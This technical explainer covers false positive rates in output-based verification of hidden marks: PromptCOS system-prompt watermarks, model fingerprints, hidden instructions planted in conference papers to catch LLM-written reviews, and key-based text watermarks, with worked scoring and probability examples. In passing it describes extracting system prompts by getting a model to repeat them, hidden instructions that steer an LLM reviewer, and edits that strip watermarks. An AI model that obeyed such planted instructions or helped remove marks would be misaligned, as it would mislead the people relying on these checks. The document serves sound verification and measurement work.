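# Measuring false positives when a hidden mark is verified from a language model's output

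## What output-based verification does and what counts as a false positive

Output-based verification checks whether an AI system uses a particular system prompt, language model or document from only the text the system returns. The owner first hides a mark in the protected item. Later, a verifier (the owner or someone acting for the owner) sends a secret query to a suspect system and searches the reply for the mark. If the reply resembles the mark closely enough, the verifier concludes that the system is using the protected item, usually without permission. A false positive occurs when the verifier reaches this conclusion about a system that does not use the item. Because the conclusion can lead to a complaint to a platform or a dispute in court, anyone who runs or judges such a check needs to know how often false positives occur.

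### System prompts and what an outsider can see

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Developers who build an application on an LLM often leave the model unchanged and write a system prompt, a block of instructions that the application places before every user's message and normally hides from the user. A minimal example is "You are a helpful AI assistant." Lee, Lv and Lee (2026) point out in *PROMPRINT* that the system prompt largely determines what the application does. Developers have built millions of applications this way for platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store and Poe.

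Some of these prompts come from an automatic optimiser, which starts from a draft, tests variants on a benchmark with known answers and keeps those that raise the score. This takes labelled data, computing time and expertise, and often produces a string that no human can read. In *PromptCOS*, the first scheme for verifying a system prompt from generated text alone, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such prompts have become intellectual property. The prompts are traded in markets, and a thief gets their performance without paying to develop them. Leaks have already exposed the system prompts of Microsoft Bing and GPT-5. Encryption offers little protection because the application has to give the model the prompt with every request, and a user may then get the model to repeat it. Lee and her co-authors add a second harm: a malicious developer can clone a popular application, attract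 its users and then redirect them to dangerous websites.

The operator of a suspect system has no reason to reveal its prompt, so the verifier must infer it from the system's behaviour. PromptCARE, a predecessor of PromptCOS, did this using token probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to every candidate for the next token before it draws one at random. These carry far more information than the drawn token alone, but outsiders often cannot get them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned token probabilities on request. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists interfaces from OpenAI and Google with documented support for up to 20 candidates per position. However, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google withdrew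 the feature from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro and that Anthropic's Claude has never had it. Even where the feature exists, it is available to developers with direct access to a model, whereas a verifier usually has access only to a finished chatbot or search tool that shows just text.

### How PromptCOS marks a prompt

PromptCOS assumes that the owner can run the target model and read its parameters, which is realistic for open-weight models. It also assumes that the thief runs the same model or a closely related one and changes the stolen prompt as little as possible, because an optimised prompt tends to lose its advantage when someone rewrites it or moves it to another model.

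The owner first inserts five auxiliary tokens into the finished prompt, at the point where the model pays least attention to the neighbouring tokens. These tokens carry most of the mark, so the original wording changes little. The method also alters five "cover tokens" in the original prompt, chosen from those the model attends to most, although Yang and colleagues describe the main prompt as untouched. The owner tunes the cover tokens so that the prompt performs badly if a thief deletes the auxiliary ones.

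Alongside the prompt, the owner optimises a five-token verification query and a three-token signal mark, so that a model given the marked prompt will answer the query with the mark. If the mark has to come directly after the query, a single randomly sampled token can change the rest of the reply, and the mark may never appear. PromptCOS therefore trains towards a target in which the mark and a filler token occur twice in a row, giving the model a second chance to produce the mark. In a test on mathematics problems with a Llama-family model, using one repetition instead of two lowered the average watermark similarity of marked prompts from 1.00 to 0.42.

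Let P be the probability that the model produces the whole repeated target when given the marked prompt and the query. The main loss is log(1 − P), which falls as P approaches 1. When the owner adjusts the prompt, the loss has two more terms, each with weight 0.5. One rewards correct answers on the benchmark, and the other penalises correct answers given after the auxiliary tokens are removed. A search procedure goes through the adjustable tokens one by one, uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist 100 replacements for each, and keeps the best if it lowers the loss. It then adjusts the query and the mark using the main loss alone, and repeats the whole process until a full round changes nothing.

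The tokens of the mark must occur in the marked prompt and must not occur in the verification query. Models tend to repeat text they have just read, so taking the mark from the prompt makes it easier to elicit. But an innocent system also reads the query, and if the query contained pieces of the mark, the system might echo them and cause a false positive. The resulting marks are strings such as "WORLDalipicker" that would rarely appear in ordinary writing. Yang and colleagues also considered trademarks and institution names, which would be easier to recognise as the owner's, but found them hard to embed.

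The PromptCOS loss does not penalise a high score from an unmarked prompt. PROMPRINT, by Lee and colleagues, leaves the system prompt unchanged and searches for a query that makes a model with that prompt start its reply with a particular token. Its loss includes ten other system prompts and pushes the token's probability down under each of them. Testing on unmarked prompts is more important for PromptCOS, because its protection of innocent systems depends on the choice of mark tokens and on whatever the verifier does afterwards.

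The verifier sends the query, finds the part of the reply that best matches the mark character by character, and records how closely they match as the watermark similarity, a score from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues deem the prompt misappropriated if the score exceeds a threshold they call empirical.

### Other items verified from output

Model developers use the same pattern to recognise their models. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) defines a fingerprint as a secret query paired with an expected response. Some developers search for pairs that their model already produces and other models do not. Others train the pair into the weights. Two cases from 2024 show why developers need to recognise their models. The developers of Llama3-V derived it from an earlier model without crediting that model, and withdrew it after outsiders compared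 the two models' behaviour. An anonymous user published miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be a company's internal model that had been shared privately for early access.

Documents can also carry a mark. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), the owner of a text collection adds pairs of invisible character strings to it. The owner then gives a suspect model one half of a pair and checks whether the model outputs the other half, which would suggest that it was trained on the collection. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the machine learning conference ICML hid instructions in submitted papers so that an LLM asked to write a peer review would include two preselected phrases. They adapted the idea from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and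 Lakkaraju, 2025). Here the suspect item is a single review, and the hidden instruction replaces the verification query.

All these schemes differ from the statistical watermarks that AI providers now apply to all of their models' ordinary output. In Google's SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), a secret key and the last few tokens steer the choice among plausible next tokens. Claude uses a version of it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Verification needs no special query, and the key also determines what unmarked text should score. In *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026), for example, the key assigns a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 to each distinct combination of a byte and the bytes before it. For unmarked text with m such combinations, the average of these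 numbers has an expected value of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(12m). At m = 300 the standard deviation is 1/60, so about one unmarked text in a hundred will average more than 0.539. The verifier can set that threshold without testing any unmarked text, although Wang and Li still calibrated on human writing in their own experiments. Verification is much harder without the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, probed Claude for its watermark from outside, and the planned decision was inconclusive. PromptCOS has no such key. An optimiser picked its mark and shaped its query to provoke that mark, and no formula gives the score that an innocent system will reach in reply, so the verifier has to measure it.

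### Positives, negatives and rates

The verifier declares the mark present when a system's score is at or above the threshold. A marked system that reaches the threshold is a true positive, and one that falls short is a false negative. An innocent system that reaches it is a false positive. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common.

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the procedure declares marked. It differs from the share of accusations that are wrong, which can be high even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose a verifier with a false positive rate of 1% checks 1,000 applications, one of which is a clone. It will accuse about ten innocent developers along with the guilty one, so most of its accusations will be wrong.

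A false positive rate is nearly useless without its unit, because rates per output, per query and per suspect can differ widely for the same procedure. If an innocent application crosses the threshold in one reply out of ten, its false positive rate per output is 10%. But if the verifier accuses a suspect after a single crossing, the application as a whole counts as a false positive.

The literature's terminology can be confusing. Yang and colleagues call the ability to separate marked from unmarked prompts "distinctiveness", and use "False-WS" for the watermark similarity measured on unmarked prompts. Because False-WS is a score, its average can be low even when a few innocent systems cross the threshold. In work on fingerprints, as Nasery and colleagues note, "reliability" usually means that no other model gives the expected response, but some researchers use the word for the true positive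 rate.

### Three events that share a name

People apply the term "false positive" to at least three events, and only some of them put an innocent party at risk.

A **chance match** occurs when a system that does not use the protected item answers the verification query with text close enough to the mark to reach the threshold, even if it does not reproduce the mark exactly. Such matches may not be purely random, because the query is an unusual string that may push different systems towards similar replies. When Yang and colleagues sent the query for "WORLDalipicker" to a model with an unmarked prompt, it began to write about a "World picker". Lee and colleagues call the corresponding event in their scheme an accidental collision, in which another system prompt happens to yield the expected first token. A chance match causes a wrongful accusation if the verifier acts on it. It is the false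 positive in the strict sense, and the kind that control runs and a well-chosen threshold can limit.

A **stray mark** is a mark that a marked system shows to ordinary users, who have never sent the verification query. Stray marks are a nuisance for the owner, whose legitimate application may return gibberish to a customer. They also help a thief, who can learn the mark and filter it out of later replies, which causes a false negative. A stray mark is not a false positive, because the system does contain the marked prompt. Yang and colleagues state that the mark never appears in replies to ordinary queries, and their appendix illustrates this with twelve replies. Even a much larger sample of these replies would not show how innocent systems respond to the verification query.

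The remaining event is **innocent presence**, in which the mark is really there but for a harmless reason. A human reviewer may notice the hidden instruction in a PDF and quote its phrases to complain about it, so the ICML organisers had a person read every flagged review. Claude's text watermark may be present only because the writer used Claude to proofread or translate, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* accordingly describes detection as not fully conclusive. A developer who bought a licence for a marked system prompt will produce the same score as one who stole it. *SkillCODER* (2026), which extends marking to the longer instruction sets known as agent skills, treats proving ownership and identifying the buyer as requiring different evidence.

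If a mark is present for an innocent reason, a verifier who treats it as proof of misuse without asking how it got there will make a wrongful accusation. A stricter threshold doesn't prevent this, because a quoted or licensed mark can match perfectly. Someone has to read the reply and check the licence records before making an accusation. Lee and colleagues go further and advise against treating even a good match as conclusive evidence of cloning. They suggest that developers use it to raise a concern with the platform operator.

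## Scoring an output against the mark

The verifier uses a single number to score how closely two strings, the suspect system's reply and the mark, agree. The scoring rule can affect the false positive rate as much as the threshold does. One innocent reply from the PromptCOS experiments scores 0.43 under the published rule and 0.85 under another reasonable one.

### The PromptCOS score step by step

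Suppose the mark has l characters, m(0) to m(l − 1), and the reply has L characters, c(0) to c(L − 1). The verifier computes the watermark similarity as follows:

1. Take the first l characters of the reply as a window.
2. Count the positions at which the window and the mark have the same character, and divide by l.
3. Move the window one character to the right and count again, until the window reaches the end of the reply.
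4. Keep the highest score.

As a formula, with [m(k) = c(i + k)] equal to 1 when the two characters agree and 0 when they differ:

watermark similarity = max over i = 0, …, L − l of (1/l) × Σ [m(k) = c(i + k)], summing over k = 0, …, l − 1

The mark may appear anywhere in the reply, so the verifier slides a window across the text. The mark may also appear several times, with some copies more garbled than others, so only the best-matching window counts. The model may alter the spelling slightly, for example by turning a singular into a plural, so the verifier gives credit for each matching character.

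This last provision works for some spelling changes and not for others. If the model replaces one letter of a 14-character mark, the score falls only to 13/14, or 0.93. If it inserts an extra letter in the middle, the letters after it shift one place to the right. A window can then line up with either half of the mark but not both, so the score drops to 0.50. An extra letter at the end does not lower the score. In one test the mark was "educaçãoscrap" and the model wrote "educaçãoscrapy", which still scores 1.00 because the window ends before the "y".

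The published formula, Equation 12 in the paper, uses the index i + k for both the window and the mark. The mark has only l characters, so the index runs past its end as soon as the window moves. The index on the mark should be k, as above. The formula also stops one window too early, because its range for i excludes L − l. As written, it never compares the mark with the last l characters of a reply, and it has no window at all for a reply that consists only of the mark. Anyone who writes code from the paper has to correct both errors and decide how to handle a reply shorter than the mark. A simple solution is to pad the reply with a character that cannot occur in the mark.

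### The "World picker" near miss

When queried for "WORLDalipicker", a 14-character mark, the unmarked prompt produced a reply that began with the heading "## World picker" and later discussed "the efficiency of World picker". Yang and colleagues report a watermark similarity of 0.07 and explain that only the initial "W" matches. They take this as proof that their method reduces false positives.

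The reported figure does not follow from their definition. The window that ends with the heading scores much higher:

```
mark      WORLDalipicker
window    # World picker
agree             ^^^^^^
```

All six letters of "picker" agree, so the watermark similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. Without the sliding step, the score is 0.14 rather than the reported 0.07, because fixing the window on the "W" also aligns the "i" of "picker" with the "i" of "ali", which makes two matches. Deleting the space and comparing "Worldpicker" with the mark from its first letter, without sliding, does give 0.07, since only the "W" matches. That may be how the figure arose, but it is not the published procedure. Two versions of the paper give the same figure with the same explanation. The code listing in each version only assembles the model's input, so it doesn't show how the score was calculated.

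The discrepancy may extend beyond this example. Yang and colleagues report the minimum distance between marked and unmarked scores for each combination of model and task. This reply comes from the mathematics task, where the lowest minimum is 0.64. But its unmarked score of 0.43 leaves a distance of at most 0.57. Either the evaluation did not include this reply, or it used a scoring rule other than the published one. If it used another rule, a verifier who implements the published formula cannot rely on the paper's averages for unmarked prompts.

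A score of 0.43 would not necessarily lead to an accusation. In their results, Yang and colleagues treat an average above 0.5 on unmarked prompts as a failure, and marked prompts average close to 1.00. But the margin is much smaller than the paper suggests, and it depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | As written | Case ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Substring (mark present intact) | 0 | 0 |
| Position-wise agreement, best window | 0.43 | 0.43 |
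| Edit similarity | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Python's difflib ratio | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Ignoring case does not change the position-wise score. A window that starts at the "W" now matches all of "world" and the stray "i", again six characters in total. No window can match both "world" and "picker", because the mark has three letters between them and the reply has only a space.

Edit similarity allows for such gaps. It uses the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. The similarity is 1 minus this distance divided by the length of the longer string. Turning "WORLDalipicker" into "World picker" takes seven edits, so the similarity is 1 − 7/14 = 0.50. If case is ignored, the only change is from "ali" to a space, which takes one replacement and two deletions, so the similarity is 1 − 3/14 = 0.79.

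The difflib module in Python's standard library finds the longest block that two strings share, then looks for further blocks to its left and right. Its ratio is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters in the shared blocks and T is the combined length of the strings, here 26. When the strings are compared as written, the blocks are "picker", "W" and "l", which gives 16/26 = 0.62. With case ignored, the blocks are "world" and "picker", which gives 22/26 = 0.85.

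The reply also shows how an innocent system can come so close. PromptCOS keeps the query's tokens out of the mark, but the score counts characters. Models usually treat "picker" and " picker" (with a leading space) as different tokens, as they do "WORLD" and "World". A query could therefore contain a near copy of part of the mark without breaking that rule, and an innocent system might echo it. Verifiers can check for this by scoring the query against the mark before sending it. If the query scores 0.4, any application that quotes its users will score at least 0.4.

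Repetition within a reply is weak evidence that a near match is genuine, since the innocent reply contains "World picker" twice. The PromptCOS score does not depend on the number of repetitions, which helps the innocent party in this case.

### What each scoring rule costs

A looser rule detects more damaged marks but also gives unrelated text a higher score. How loose the rule needs to be depends on how often real marks are damaged in the output.

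The strictest test requires the whole reply to equal the mark. It would miss all three marked replies that Yang and colleagues print, because each continues after the mark. A **substring search** checks only whether the mark occurs intact somewhere in the reply. It finds the mark in all three and scores "World picker" as zero.

A substring search may be good enough for PromptCOS. In seven of the eight combinations of model and task, marked prompts had an average watermark similarity of 1.00, so nearly all of those replies must have contained the mark intact. The exception, Gemma 2 on question answering, averaged 0.95, which could come from many slightly misspelt marks, which the search would miss, or from a few complete failures, which no scoring rule could fix. Padding the stolen prompt with generic instructions, or telling the model not to produce suspicious output, lowered the average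 by at most 0.09 in any combination. On this evidence, partial credit finds few extra marks, but it raises the "World picker" score from 0 to 0.43.

Paraphrasing removes some marks more easily than others. Rao and colleagues tested three kinds of mark for peer reviews, including a prescribed opening phrase and an invented citation such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)". When they had a second LLM paraphrase the marked reviews, none kept the opening phrase. The citation survived in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, because rewording a sentence doesn't require changing a name or a year.

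A verifier can also restrict where the mark may appear. Yang and colleagues compared PromptCOS with a text-only adaptation of its predecessor, PromptCARE, which scores only the text at the position where the mark should start. This method makes one comparison per reply, whereas a sliding window makes more comparisons in longer replies, which makes a chance match more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sliding raises the scores of unmarked prompts somewhat. But a fixed position works only if the model puts the mark there. The adapted method's scores for marked prompts averaged 0.98 or more on Gemma 2 but only 0.11 to 0.13 on a DeepSeek model trained to reason, which may write something else first. The two methods also embed their marks differently, so the scoring rule is not the only possible cause of the gap.

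**Edit distance** is the natural choice if someone is likely to add or remove characters. To find the mark in a long reply, the verifier needs a version that can start and stop anywhere. Number the characters of both strings from 1, and let D(i, j) be the fewest edits between the first i characters of the mark and some stretch of the reply ending at character j. Then D(0, j) = 0, D(i, 0) = i, and D(i, j) is the smallest of

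- D(i − 1, j) + 1, if the reply lacks a character of the mark;
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, if the reply has an extra character;
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two characters differ.

The score is 1 − minⱼ D(l, j)/l. Comparing the mark with the whole reply would be useless because the surrounding text lowers the similarity too much. The difflib ratio between a 14-character mark and a 1,000-character reply cannot exceed 28/1,014, or about 0.03, even if the reply contains the mark intact.

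The best edit similarity in a reply can never be lower than the best position-wise score, because replacing a mismatched character is an allowed edit. This helps with damaged marks, but it can also raise the scores of innocent text. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, measured both the benefit and the drawback. Their scheme hides an identifying number in generated text, one bit per token, and the verifier looks for the nearest of about 16.8 million valid bit sequences. They tested both rules on undisturbed texts of 127 tokens, with a false positive rate of at most 1%. For an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, position-wise comparison recovered the right number in 90.2% of texts and edit distance in 61.6%. For an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the figures were 96.3% and 76.4%. The gap was under two percentage points for models without instruction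 tuning, whose output takes up the hidden bits more reliably.

When someone edits the text, edit distance works better than position-wise comparison. Janas and colleagues found position-wise comparison brittle under these attacks because one inserted or deleted token shifts all later bits. With edit distance, the verifier still recovered the number in nearly 60% of texts after an attacker inserted random words amounting to 10% of the tokens. The percentages don't carry over to PromptCOS, whose marks are much shorter and use letters instead of bits, but the same trade-off applies. Edit distance helps if the verifier expects insertions and deletions, but otherwise it mostly makes innocent replies score closer to the mark.

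**Semantic scores** compare meaning. BERTScore pairs each token of one text with the most similar token of the other, using the vectors that a language model assigns to them. Yang and colleagues used it for a baseline that sends the suspect system the prompt itself and checks whether the reply resembles what a system already holding that prompt would return. Marked prompts averaged 0.83 and unmarked prompts 0.73. In three of the eight combinations, the minimum distance between the two was negative, so at least one unmarked prompt scored higher than a marked one. The baseline has no signal mark, so it is an imperfect test of whether BERTScore can find one. Still, a string like "WORLDalipicker" has no settled meaning to compare, and two ordinary texts in the same language and format can score as fairly similar whatever their origin. Semantic scores make more sense when the expected response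 is a sentence that a thief might reword.

The verifier can also check a **parsed answer**. The query asks for a reply in a set format, and a program extracts one field and compares it with the expected value. The first-token check in PROMPRINT by Lee and colleagues is a minimal case. Parsing ignores everything outside the field, so a longer reply is no more likely to match by chance. Chance matches are more common when fewer answers are plausible. If the field holds one of four letters and systems without the mark choose evenly, about a quarter of them will match. A parser can also fail because a model adds quotation marks or an introductory sentence. The verifier should count these replies separately, because the system may still contain the mark.

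### The 80% rule for translated marks

Rao and colleagues reported results for one of their marks under both exact and looser matching. The mark was a five-part opening phrase, such as "This paper explores the problem". Each part came from a short list, giving 2 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 1,200 possible phrases. In one experiment, they wrote the hidden instruction in French for models that read a PDF as an image and would miss invisible text. Translation into French and back often changed the wording, so they also counted openings with 80% similarity to the mark.

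| Model | Exact match | 80% similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web application | 5% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, programming interface | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 40% |

The looser rule found more marks with every model, but it still missed at least 60% of them. The description of the experiment does not define "80% similarity", which could refer to words, characters or edits. The choice affects how many human-written reviews would match. If it means that four of the five parts must agree, a given opening matches its own phrase and every phrase that differs from it in one part, or 1 + (1 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 5) = 18 phrases out of 1,200. A human reviewer who happens to begin with one of the 1,200 phrases would then match a randomly chosen mark with probability 1.5%, compared with 0.08% under exact matching.

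In this experiment, choosing a more robust mark worked far better than loosening the matching rule. With the same French instruction and exact matching, the invented citation appeared in 92% to 97% of reviews.

### Case, accents, spaces and tokens

Before scoring, the verifier must decide which character differences to ignore. Software between the model and the verifier may change capitals, accents or line breaks, which can give a real mark a bad score. But each difference the verifier ignores makes the mark less distinct from ordinary text.

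Case matters for a mark such as "WORLDalipicker" because its odd capitals help make it unlikely to appear by chance. Ignoring case raises the edit similarity of "World picker" from 0.50 to 0.79, so it makes sense only if the suspect application is known to change case, for instance by displaying every reply in lower case.

**Accented letters** can cause a false negative that is invisible on screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent "ç" as one character or as a "c" followed by a combining cedilla. "educaçãoscrap" has 13 characters in the first form and 15 in the second. If the mark is in one form and the reply in the other, a perfect copy scores only 7/13, or 0.54. Converting both strings to the same standard form, such as NFC, solves the problem without making visibly different letters equal. Stripping accents goes further than necessary, since it also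 turns "ă" and "ę" into common letters that unrelated text is more likely to match.

Spaces can raise or lower the score. One PromptCOS mark for coding tasks is "Să Więmedad pessi", and an unmarked prompt returned "kac miniatur miniatur miniatur". The best window scores 3/17, or 0.18, and two of the three matching characters are spaces. Removing all spaces from both strings lowers the score to 2/15, or 0.13. The same step raises the "World picker" reply from 0.43 to 0.50, because a window over its second mention of the phrase then matches one more "l". A milder alternative is to treat any run of spaces and line breaks as one space, which also protects a mark that the application has wrapped across two lines.

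Tokens are a poor unit for comparing an output with the mark. A PromptCOS mark has only three, so position-wise agreement could take only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The verifier also receives text, which it would have to split into tokens again without knowing for certain which model produced it. Even with the right model's tokenizer, the resulting tokens can differ from the originals. Janas and colleagues cite measurements on Llama 2 in which at least one token changed in 33.6% of 200-token texts. They propose checking every token during generation and replacing any that would change when the text is split again, which adds about 1.2% to the generation time. A prompt owner cannot do this on somebody else's system. Comparing characters avoids the problem, but characters are not independent evidence either, since a model that generates "picker" as one token matches six characters with a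 single choice.

A few test strings will reveal most mistakes in the code, whatever rule the verifier adopts. Under the published PromptCOS score, the mark alone and a long reply that ends with the mark should both score 1.00. A copy of a 14-character mark with an extra letter in the middle should score about 0.50, and the "World picker" reply should score 0.43.

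## How high unrelated outputs score by chance

Unrelated replies get PromptCOS scores well above zero because any two texts of reasonable length in the same alphabet share some letters, and the score measures the best agreement anywhere in the reply. The size of this effect depends on the lengths of the mark and the reply, so a score of 0.5 can be routine for one mark and very unusual for another. A short calculation gives the score expected from chance alone, but real replies can score far higher.

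### A model of pure chance

Suppose each character of an unrelated reply matches the mark character aligned with it with probability q, independently of its neighbours. Two letters picked at random from English text are the same about 6.7% of the time, compared with 3.8% if all 26 letters were equally common, so q = 0.07 is a reasonable starting value.

The number of matches in one window, X, then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in l tosses of a biased coin:

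P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(l, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(l − j), summing over j = k, …, l

Here C(l, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of l. With a 14-character mark, a window has about one match on average, and one window in 55,000 has seven or more.

But the verifier keeps the best of all the windows. A reply of L characters has N = L − l + 1 of them. If they were independent, the probability that the best one has at least k matches would be

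1 − (1 − P(X ≥ k))^N

A reply of 1,013 characters, or about 170 English words, has 1,000 windows for a 14-character mark:

| Matches out of 14 | Score | Chance in one window | Chance in the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0.29 | 1.4% | almost 100% |
| 5 or more | 0.36 | 0.20% | 86% |
| 6 or more | 0.43 | 0.022% | 19% |
| 7 or more | 0.50 | 0.0018% | 1.8% |
| 8 or more | 0.57 | 0.00012% | 0.1% |

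Among replies with no connection to the mark, about two in three have a best match of exactly 5 of 14, and about one in 50 reaches 7 of 14.

The windows overlap, so they are not independent. Each character of the reply is compared with up to 14 positions in the mark. High-scoring windows tend to cluster if the mark repeats a letter many times, but the effect is small for marks with few repeated letters. *Poisson approximation* (2019), a survey of the mathematics of rare events, covers the closely related problem of finding long matches between two random sequences, which arises in the study of DNA. The number of such matches is close to what independent rare events would produce, and similar results hold when a match may contain a few errors. The figure for 7 of 14 does not depend on independence, because the chance that at least one window reaches 7 cannot exceed the sum of the chances for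 each window, which is 1,000 × 0.0018%, or 1.8%.

The choice of q matters more. Raising it from 0.07 to 0.10 increases the chance of reaching 7 of 14 in 1,000 windows from 1.8% to 17%. The right value depends on the mark, because q is the average frequency of the mark's own characters in the replies. For "WORLDalipicker", q is about 0.036, counting its five capitals as zero because they hardly ever match ordinary prose, and averaging the English frequencies of the other nine letters over all 14 positions. At that value, that chance falls to about 0.02%. Roughly one character in six of English prose is a space, so a mark that contains spaces will match more often than one made only of letters.

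The model can also be used to check published scores. Yang and colleagues report an average of 0.07 for unmarked prompts with Gemma 2 on mathematics. Under the model, a single window would average the same score, and the best of even 100 windows would nearly always score higher. This is another reason to suspect that their evaluation did not use the published sliding-window formula, unless the replies were extremely short.

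### Reply length and mark length

The same calculation for other lengths, again with q = 0.07, gives the following:

| Mark length | Windows | Most likely best match | Chance of matching at least half the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 3 (0.60) | 95% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4 (0.40) | 27% |
| 14 | 100 | 4 (0.29) | 0.2% |
| 14 | 1,000 | 5 (0.36) | 1.8% |
| 14 | 10,000 | 6 (0.43) | 17% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 6 (0.30) | 0.03% |

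The best score rises with the logarithm of the reply's length. In this range, each extra matching character is about ten times rarer, so a reply has to be about ten times longer to gain one. But the chance of crossing a fixed threshold rises almost in proportion to the length while that chance is small. Going from 100 windows to 10,000 raises the usual best score only from 0.29 to 0.43, but makes a half match about 90 times as likely.

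A longer mark protects much better against chance matches. A 5-character mark is close to useless with partial credit, because 95% of unrelated replies of this length will match at least three of its characters. Only about 0.2% will match it exactly, so anyone who has to use a very short mark should require the whole string. PromptCOS fixes the mark's length at three tokens but doesn't fix the number of characters. The printed examples have 13 to 17 characters, but three short tokens could total five or six, so an owner who plans to use a fixed threshold should also set a minimum length in characters.

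The procedure must cap how much text is scored, because a longer reply is more likely to match by chance. The operator of the suspect system controls the length of its replies. With the same threshold, an operator whose application writes essays runs a much higher risk of being falsely accused than one whose application answers in a sentence. The verifier should decide how many characters to score before sending the query, ignore everything after that point, and use the same cap in every control run. A verifier who chooses the cap after reading the reply can extend it until something matches.

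A cap can also make the verifier miss real marks. In the three marked replies that Yang and colleagues print, the mark comes at or near the beginning, so a cap of a few hundred characters would have missed none of them. But a model trained to reason may write several paragraphs before it produces the mark. The owner can check this by running the marked prompt many times and noting where the mark first appears.

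### Where real replies depart from the model

The model of chance matches treats a reply as a string of unrelated letters, but real replies consist of words, and a single word can match a large part of the mark.

The PromptCOS mark "educaçãoscrap" begins with "educação", the Portuguese word for education, which makes up eight of its 13 characters. Any reply that contains this word in lower case, followed by at least five more characters, therefore scores at least 0.62. Under the binomial model, about one unrelated reply in 1,900 would score that high over 1,000 windows, but a tutoring application for Brazilian schools might score that high in most of its replies. If the threshold were 0.5, the verifier would accuse the application's developer because the replies contain an everyday word.

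The "World picker" reply shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The probability model gives a chance of about one in 8,500 that some window out of 1,000 will match all six letters of "picker". But a language model that has started to write about pickers produces all six letters together. For chance matches, the mark behaves more like two or three words or fragments than like 14 separate characters.

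Letter frequencies also can't predict how often an innocent system will repeat a part of the query that resembles the mark. That rate depends on how the application usually responds and on how the query is worded.

Strange queries can also push a model into a loop, as in the "miniatur" reply from the coding task. A model given a marked prompt fell into the same loop on an ordinary query, and Yang and colleagues note that such output can also occur without a watermark. The loop probably comes from the underlying model, whatever the prompt.

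Looping can lower or raise the false positive rate, depending on the mark. Once an output starts repeating "miniatur" followed by a space, the loop contains only nine different windows, however long it runs. For most marks, this makes a high score less likely than in varied prose. But if the mark resembles the looped word, every innocent system that falls into the same loop will match it. A hundred looping replies from applications built on the same model give the verifier little more evidence than one reply does.

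### The precedent of key-based watermarks

Researchers working on statistical watermarks had a similar problem with repetition, even though the secret key gave them a formula for the false positive rate. In one widely used scheme, the key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green", and the watermarked model favours those tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, about a quarter of the tokens in unmarked text should be green by chance, and a large excess suggests a watermark.

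Researchers had previously checked this reasoning on only about 500 unmarked texts. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran the detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens with ten different keys, which gave a million results for each setting. The observed false positive rates were much higher than the theoretical ones.

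Part of the problem was that the statistical test assumed the scores follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for short or repetitive texts, especially at very low false positive rates. The rest came from repeated phrases. The same context followed by the same token always gets the same colour, so each repeat adds to the count without adding new evidence.

Suppose one combination of context and token accounts for 60 of a text's 100 tokens, and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. The expected number of green tokens is 25. If the repeated combination is green, and a quarter of the other 40 tokens are too, the count is 70, more than ten standard deviations above the expected value. By the formula, this should practically never happen, but for this text it would happen with about one key in four, because that is how often the repeated combination is green. Fernandez and colleagues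 found a real example in a short Wikipedia article about a genus of insects, where line breaks and list symbols repeated many times. The test gave a probability of 10⁻²¹ that unmarked text would score so high.

The observed false positive rates matched the theory after two corrections, except for a slight excess in the variant that ignores the preceding tokens. The first correction replaced the normal approximation with exact distributions, and the second counted each combination of context and token only once per text. Longer contexts also helped because they repeat less often. But to match the theory through longer contexts alone, the detector would have needed far more than eight preceding tokens, and the more tokens it uses, the more easily someone can erase the watermark by editing the text.

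Later developers adopted both the counting rule and the large tests. *ByteMark*, by Wang and Li, counts each combination once. In their comparison, counting every repeat produced false positive rates of 5.1% on Chinese text and 4.0% on German, at a threshold meant to give 2.28%. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a check on one million unmarked Wikipedia passages.

These corrections deal with repetition within a text. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found that repetition across texts can still make a particular key unreliable. They tested 1,000 keys per scheme on up to 10,000 unmarked texts from each of 12 collections, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. For the green-token scheme, the average rate over all keys was at most 0.90% on every collection, but on the worst collection, 14.7% of the keys had a rate above 1.5%. Fernandez and colleagues had pooled the results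 of their ten keys, so their test could not reveal differences between keys.

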